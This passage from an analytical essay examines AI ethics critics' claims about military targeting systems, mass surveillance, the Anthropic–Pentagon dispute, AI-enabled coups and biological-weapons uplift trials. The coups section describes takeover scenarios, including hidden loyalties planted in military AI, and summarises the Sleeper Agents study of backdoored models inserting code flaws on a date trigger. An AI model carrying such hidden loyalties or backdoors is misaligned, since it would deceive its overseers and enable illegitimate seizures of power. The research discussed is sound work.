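Accidents support both sides. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving at them. Arkin cited the case as an example of people under stress seeing what they expect. In 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

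Arkin's claim is conditional, so it is hard to refute. Sharkey's technical objections have probably weakened as computer vision has improved, but his point about weighing lives against military advantage is still nearly as strong. A comparison of civilian deaths with and without autonomous weapons would help settle the question. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people still see AI as a way to reduce such deaths, but armies have released little data that would show whether they are right.

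### The record so far

The first suspected autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued retreating fighters with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish aircraft. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously in the attack or killed anyone. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

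In Ukraine, jamming has driven the move towards autonomy. A remote-controlled drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link, so engineers have given many drones software that flies the final approach after the pilot picks a target on a screen. This is not full autonomy, because a person has chosen the target. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight. Seventeen years after Sharkey and his colleagues began, activists themselves say that armed forces have used independently striking drones in a few instances but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

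Systems that recommend targets spread much faster. In November 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 described the Gospel, a system the Israeli military used to recommend buildings for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military, had said that his forces once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

In April 2024 +972 reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individuals were to be militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described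 Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The most important conflict between the two accounts is over how much checking people did. David Kovar, a specialist with US defence contracts, supported the officers' account in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), saying that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets.

US forces have used AI in war for longer than most people knew. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) draws on a new book by the journalist Katrina Manson to show that they took Project Maven's software into Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, the survivor, the three men inside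 were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The other two died and Barakat lost an arm, but the military rejected his claim.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where recorded harm rose after the software arrived. This counts against Arkin's prediction, but it can't show that Maven caused the rise. The number of strikes that relied on Maven is still classified, and American commanders were also fighting under looser rules in Somalia from 2017.

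### Why some critics look past full autonomy

Khlaaf calls the distinction between recommendation systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". She points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, which gets worse when people are short of time. An officer who approves every name after a glance counts as a human in the loop, but the result may be much the same without him.

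On 28 July 2026 AI Now and Airwars published Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of how this could happen. It follows an invented attack through six stages, from data collection to the assessment afterwards, and every kind of AI in it is one that armies already have. Software flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a message, which a program translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the human translator is off duty. Another program matches the phone to a 30-year-old named Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to class him as an enemy fighter.

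The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated posts, calls to members of the opposing army and three journeys past one of its bases. He runs out of time, skips the rest and confirms the score. A drone's camera then classifies some figures loading trucks as men of military age from their size and the way they walk, and someone urgently recommends a strike. Every stage has a weakness known to researchers, and the later stages use the earlier results without checking them. By the time a person sees the case, he is mostly reviewing the output of programs.

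Antipov (2026) explains to Russian readers in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* that the story is fictional because real systems are secret. Airwars also used a finding from a recent book on American military AI that in some operations people directly carried out only two of the six stages and partly supervised one more. An invented case can show how errors pass from one program to the next, but not how often they do. The writers naturally chose a case in which nearly everything was doubtful.

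Khlaaf gave an example of such an error from the Associated Press, which found that software used by the Israeli military had confused the Arabic for "payment" with something like "payload", putting people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, so the case supports her warning about translation but also shows that human review is sometimes useful. She put the accuracy of these systems at 30 to 60 per cent, which she said was not very different from indiscriminate targeting. She didn't name the systems or tests behind the figure, and accuracy varies widely by task.

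Armies want the software because it is fast, but its speed also makes checking difficult. Newcastle University (2026) cites a Georgetown University investigation which found that one US Army corps had used AI to cut an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said during the 2026 war with Iran that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September doubted that a final human decision was enough. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) presents a major's case for "meaningful human control", campaigners' term for a decision that a person has the time and information to make.

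It can also be impossible to find out afterwards what part AI played in a strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked the US military about a strike that had killed a civilian, it replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Khlaaf said the same uncertainty applied to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, where she put civilian casualties at 160. American forces were using Claude through Maven at the time, but no outsider has shown that AI chose the school.

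In June 2026 more than 200 organisations and advocates demanded a halt to AI in kill chains, whether or not a human approves the target. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies as well as governments to stop supplying AI for this use. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reported the signatories' warning that a human in the loop might merely be "rubber-stamping" deaths. Their demand is much broader than the one Sharkey's committee made in 2009. It is also harder to define in law, because translation or mapping software used in a kill chain can also help an army avoid civilians.

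### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted binding rules by 2026, and campaigners hoped these would come from the review conference held in Geneva that November.

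Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia had delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia and the United States then weakened the text. Delegates proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included a promise to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

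The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement while admitting that others might view it less favourably. Stop Killer Robots called the agreement watered down. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

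Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since its supporters negotiated it separately after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the 1997 ban.

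## Mass surveillance and authoritarian rule: a harm treated as already present

AI ethics critics describe mass surveillance as already happening, whereas the campaigners who first asked governments to ban autonomous weapons acknowledged that nobody had built a fully autonomous one. Bender and Hanna list mass surveillance among existing harms, and in October 2025 their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered a report by Gebru's institute, DAIR, on how Amazon surveils and punishes its delivery drivers. Governments do use AI to watch people, but "AI surveillance" can mean either a face scan at an airport or a state reading everybody's messages, and there is far more evidence of the first.

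### What language models change

To watch a population, a government has to collect data, link each person's records, identify people, score them and act on the scores.

Governments collect data with cameras and phone taps, and buy more from data brokers. Older machine learning turned the recordings into database entries. A plate reader, for example, converts a picture of a car into its registration number. Language models add less here, although the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, has warned that police could use AI to run fake accounts that chat with people online and get them to name their friends.

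Linking surveillance records used to be slow. Kugler explains in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?* that plate readers, face databases and social media monitoring were separate tools that analysts had to connect by hand. Older software could easily join two records that shared an identifier such as a phone number, but a language model may also connect records that don't, such as a complaint about a landlord and a forum post describing the same flat. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points "used to be computationally impractical".

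Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and returns the stored photographs with the most similar lists. Language models have changed little about this, but they can narrow down who wrote an anonymous text. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving models the comments from 520 Reddit accounts and asking for private facts about the writers, such as where they lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people.

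Older scoring programs needed structured data, such as a person's age and number of arrests. A language model can score free text, including opinions. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called it "frighteningly plausible" that someone could use powerful AI to list everyone who disagreed with the government, even people who had never said so. Enforcement has changed least, since a program can issue a fine but officers still have to make arrests.

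The biggest change is that reading people's messages has become much cheaper. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, and still could not read everything. Suppose a million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. Reading a year's worth at 250 words a minute would keep about 24,000 people busy full time. In 2025, some small commercial models cost ten cents per million tokens (word fragments), so one could process the same text for about $100,000, plus the cost of collecting and storing it. In *AI and Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that governments that already tracked people would start to spy on what they said.

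The results may still be wrong, and errors can be hard to detect. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of a model that flags someone as a threat, but the person never attacks anyone. Nobody can tell whether the model made a mistake or something stopped the person from attacking.

### Xinjiang, Clearview and American immigration enforcement

In the best-documented case of mass surveillance, much of the software's logic appears to have consisted of simple rules. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which Uyghurs and other Muslims to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch and Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app that officers used with it. The system treated people as suspicious for using too much electricity, avoiding the front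 door, or having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones. If someone drove a car registered to another person, the app told an officer to investigate.

Later that year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published Chinese government documents showing that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. China's embassy in London called the documents fabricated, but the app and the leak came from different sources and both fit what former detainees have described, so the evidence of repression is strong. It is weaker evidence about AI, because officers typed in much of the data and the rules were crude.

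Clearview AI, a New York company, made it easy for American police to identify strangers. By January 2020, when The New York Times exposed the practice, the company had copied about three billion photographs from social media and other websites. An officer could upload a picture and get back likely matches with links. Randal Quran Reid spent six days in jail after police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022 over handbag thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The Times reported that Louisiana detectives had relied on a Clearview match, but their request for a warrant mentioned only a "credible source".

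Detroit police used a different company's software when they arrested Williams and Woodruff, so the problem isn't limited to Clearview. By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology. These cases are evidence of the harm done when detectives trust a match without checking it, but weaker evidence of control over a whole population.

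American immigration enforcement comes closer to that. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents had an app called Mobile Fortify that could compare a face in the street with about 200 million government images. According to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the department would keep their photographs for 15 years even if they were citizens. In January 2026 the site reported court testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman.

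ICE also uses language models. Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published that month, includes a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) cites a report that the department uses AI to monitor journalists, protesters and legal observers.

Other accounts are less reliable. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* repeats a Reuters story that Elon Musk's team was using AI to search Environmental Protection Agency staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency called the story "categorically false".

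### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

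In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to mass surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. He said the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". A surveillance programme he objected to could therefore be lawful. He objected to the weapons only because he thought present AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. He said they "may prove critical" to national defence, and had offered to help make them more reliable. Buolamwini's objection is more fundamental, since she would oppose an armed robot even if it never made a mistake.

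Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

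The two sides disagreed about what the dispute was about. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that the talks collapsed because the Pentagon wanted to be able to analyse Americans' internet histories and chatbot conversations in bulk. Both accounts could be true if the department doesn't count the analysis of lawfully acquired data as mass surveillance.

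Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

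Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under this law was illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair hearing beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Once the military has installed Claude, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI elsewhere.

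The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in that operation, though Amodei later told the department that he had no objection.

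Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress meant deliberate subversion and deceit, not a supplier's "honest and upfront" limits on how customers use its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

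The two laws define the risk differently, so both courts could be right about the statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The courts reached opposite conclusions on the constitutional claims. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted, because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI. He also held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to exclude the company first and hear from it afterwards. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit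 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How the critics read the dispute

The critics share Anthropic's stated worries about surveillance and weapons but don't regard it as an ally. In their March 2026 newsletter, Hanna and colleagues granted that any company's resistance to Trump was noteworthy, but added that "Anthropic is no hero here". They took up Naomi Klein's argument that military contracts are a bailout for AI companies, which can't make a profit by selling to consumers. If she is right, Anthropic and OpenAI both need the military as a customer, whatever terms each asks for. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* also found "no real hero", and noted that Claude is integrated with products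 from Palantir, a company deeply invested in surveillance.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to how companies build the models. She told Communications of the ACM in June 2026 that the training data, which companies often scrape from the web or buy from brokers, gives the models abilities that help states monitor people. In September she told The Intercept that letting AI companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. In another comment, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, she doubted that companies whose guardrails fail in harmless cases could make them work in "complex military and surveillance operations".

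The facts of the case support part of this criticism. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual, so Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The surveillance restriction also protected only Americans, and did so incompletely. Just Security explains that American agencies spying on foreigners also collect Americans' messages, which the government doesn't count as domestic surveillance. But the critics' suspicion of Anthropic's motives explains less of what happened, because the company already had an agreement worth up to $200 million and could have kept it by giving in.

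### What is on record and what is a forecast

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* shows how easily a writer can slide from predicted surveillance to surveillance that already exists. It opens "in the near future", with systems that detect every litterer and jaywalker and fine them on the spot. It then describes the real case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who had lost his job, could not repay his loans and was on a blacklist when he visited Beijing. Cameras recognised him at a junction, and a billboard displayed his face, name and ID number beside a message that he was untrustworthy. His case is good evidence that a city can find and shame a debtor, but much weaker evidence that any government will soon catch every offence.

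Just Security distinguishes more carefully between what has already happened and what language models could add. The FBI has searched databases that include foreign intelligence for information about Americans millions of times, and a court called its violations of the rules "persistent and widespread". The violations included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. The added harm from language models is still mostly a possibility. At present an analyst has to enter an American's name or email address to retrieve that person's messages, and the system records the search. A model asked who was organising a protest could identify someone without an analyst entering their name, so the log would show no search for that person. It is hard to know whether agencies do this, because any analysis by the court that oversees the programme is classified.

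Some evidence suggests that officials want such tools. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account, apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other people described as high-risk. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system.

No public evidence yet confirms that a government has used language models to read a whole population's messages. Critics are right to call face recognition and the monitoring of Uyghurs, immigrants and delivery drivers present harms, but they are forecasting when they describe a state that reads everything. The forecast is strong because the data and the models exist and some governments have an obvious motive, but it uses the same kind of reasoning that Bender and colleagues applied to extremist recruitment in 2021.

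### Coups and permanent dictatorship

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that advanced AI could make it possible to seize power without such cooperation, even in an established democracy.

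A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could hide a loyalty to himself in systems that the army later installs. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and persuade the public. The hidden loyalty scenario has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But the whole argument depends on AI being more broadly capable than people, and most of it also depends on armed forces trusting such systems with their weapons.

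Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The Pentagon dispute is an awkward case for them because Anthropic's restrictions were a check on the government, but a company that decides how military software behaves is also one of the dangers they describe.

Such a regime might then last a long time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to soften when a leader dies and his successors lose faith in the system, so technology that helped rulers detect disloyalty could prolong totalitarian rule. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman added that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and keep enforcing them after his death.

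The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues offer some evidence for the milder claim in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. This suggests that surveillance helps a government keep order for some years. The study can't show that a dictatorship would be permanent, and regimes also fall to foreign armies, rival elites and bankruptcy.

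In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarianism among the risks they take most seriously. But they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, so an army of obedient machines would be a long way off. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* comes closer to accepting that the harm could be permanent. It argues that same-sex relationships and marijuana became acceptable only because people could experiment with them while they were still illegal. If surveillance stops such experiments, it argues, social progress becomes "impossible".

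Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher critical of AI, wrote *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) about Musk's cost-cutting team in the American government. He argued that officials could take decisions away from civil servants merely by claiming that AI could make them. The coup he describes works even if the software is bad, unlike Davidson's, which depends on machines that can do the jobs of soldiers and officials.

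As far as is known, Bender, Hanna and Gebru have not discussed Davidson's report. They could not dismiss it by saying that machines have no will, because the machines in it do what their owners tell them. They could object that the systems don't work well enough. That objection would be weak against the risk of repression, since the authorities in Xinjiang needed only crude rules to send thousands of people to camps in a week. It is stronger against the risk of coups, because a ruler who had dismissed his army would depend on the machines that replaced it.

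## Biological weapons: a risk on which critics disagree

AI ethics critics who have written about biological weapons disagree about how seriously to take the risk that someone will use AI to make one. Marcus accepts the danger, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather guard the materials an attacker needs than restrict AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker think the subject has distracted governments from what armies already do with AI. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help.

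### The charge of distraction

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) objected that the debate about AI and national security focused overwhelmingly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It called these themes "hypothetical and narrow" and said they had crowded out discussion of the AI that armies use to watch people and pick targets.

Much of their complaint is about the rules this focus produced. Officials who fear that a very powerful model will help someone build a weapon need a way to recognise such models, and the amount of computing used in training is easy to count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it had learned mainly from biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out that almost no existing model reached the threshold,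 so the models that armed forces were already trying out were exempt. Researchers had also shown that much less computing could produce equally capable models. Because a rule like this depends on computing and not on use, it exempts a small model that helps choose bombing targets but covers an enormous one with only harmless uses.

The order also asked who held a powerful model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how well the holders protected them. Khlaaf and colleagues thought keeping weights secret was futile, because an attacker can use a model's answers to extract its training data or train an imitation. They wanted governments to worry instead about the personal data in commercial models' training sets, because an army can also use that data to draw up target lists. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, for example, Whittaker said Ukraine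 couldn't build a system like Israel's Lavender because it had no detailed surveillance data on Russia's population.

The objection to computing thresholds is sound whether or not the biological risk is real, and President Trump rescinded the order anyway. The argument about weights is weaker, because an imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, while a thief with the weights has the whole model and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

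*Mind the Gap* contains little about biology. It describes CBRN risks as hypothetical, citing the research organisation RAND, whose trial had found that language models gave no significant help. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, introduced it with the milder claim that CBRN concerns "are not most pressing", which could be true even if the biological risk is serious.

Khlaaf and colleagues were partly forecasting too. They acknowledged that Lavender and Israel's other targeting systems were not general-purpose models like ChatGPT, but treated them as a precedent for how militaries would use such models in war. They turned out to be right, since American forces were using Claude through Maven by 2026. They accepted the forecast about targeting because a precedent and existing technology supported it, so they need a reason to think the forecast about biology has less support.

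### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restrictions on models because a request often doesn't show what the user is doing. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they gave the example of someone who asks for a persuasive email. The request looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so restrictions strict enough to stop the thief would also stop the shoe seller. They concluded that email filters and secure browsers protect people better than restrictions on models do, and that the equivalent for biology is to check what people buy.

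A report Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how hard it is to judge intent in biology. According to Common Dreams, the company had closed accounts in five cases over eight months because of research on dangerous diseases. One user wanted help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute. Anthropic found no proof of ill intent and acknowledged that the work might have been legitimate, such as vaccine research. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. But Anthropic also suspected that the users were hiding who or where they were, or had ties to a government or military in a country it had barred, which a company that sells laboratory supplies might never have noticed.

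In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's biological and cyber risks justified unusual government powers over what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to these risks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

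Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting models would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and they estimate that these models are only months behind the best closed ones. A longer delay would require governments to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks, measures that also work against an attacker who has never used a chatbot.

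Some of these defences barely exist. When Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* appeared in early 2026, no American law required companies to screen DNA orders. Biden's order would have made federally funded researchers buy from companies that did. Trump replaced it with a promise of a broader rule, but officials missed the deadline for writing one, and two senators had only just introduced a bill. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected this work, and they accept that delaying a model's release by a few months could give defenders time to prepare. The two kinds of defence are therefore less opposed than they suggest in their essay. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that most measures that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI, but he also suggested that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease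 out of their training data.

### From information to release

Someone planning a biological attack would need reliable information, hands-on laboratory skills, materials and equipment, a way to produce enough of the agent, and a way to release it. Failure at any of these stages can stop the attack.

The usual claim is that language models make information about biological weapons easier to get. Sceptics first answered that search engines had already done so. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that asking one question is starkly different from "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself.

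The dispute then moved to hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge because people learn it by practice and rarely write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the remaining obstacles, along with materials and specialised equipment. In spring 2025 SecureBio tested whether models had acquired some of this knowledge by asking them to work out what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of the expert virologists who tried the same kind of problem. Götting's explanation was that people call this knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to hold all the scattered pieces in their heads, whereas a language model does not. His colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, went further and warned biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a safeguard, since some forms of misuse need only basic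 laboratory skills.

A chatbot can't supply materials, and producing and releasing an agent are hard even for organised groups. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical nerve agent but bungled its release on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people, far fewer than it might have. Götting says researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work, so it is unclear how much a good planning assistant would have helped the cult.

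Knowledge may also never have been the main obstacle to biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in all of history, too few to show what has been holding people back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made a similar point in 2024 but added that the rarity of attacks was no reason to ignore AI. Few people have both the skill and the wish to kill strangers with a disease. Dario Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the wish. If it does, biologists' good record would be less reassuring.

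### The trials of 2024

Researchers can't ethically test whether AI helps people carry out attacks, so they test whether it helps with some of the work. Most of these trials measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve with the tools they already have. Anthropic argues that AI should be compared with the most accessible alternative, which is usually the internet.

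RAND ran one of the first trials, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares it with later ones. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts and its model Claude 3 also found no significant uplift.

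OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* notes that the participants worked alone and had five hours. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students gained less. OpenAI found neither gain statistically significant and reported that GPT-4 posed at most a slight risk.

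Marcus thought the results should leave people "more worried than comforted". OpenAI had applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests, because one of them is likely to look significant by chance. Marcus said the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and that a single test of the combined scores would have given a statistically significant result. He also noted that groups of 25 were too small to rule out an important effect.

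He was right that a failure to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. But he relied heavily on small numbers, pointing out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at one stage of the planning, against one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 had made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it about one time in six. He also compared the experts' better scores on all five stages to five coins landing the same way, but the same people did all five stages, so the scores weren't independent.

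### Better advice and the same old laboratory

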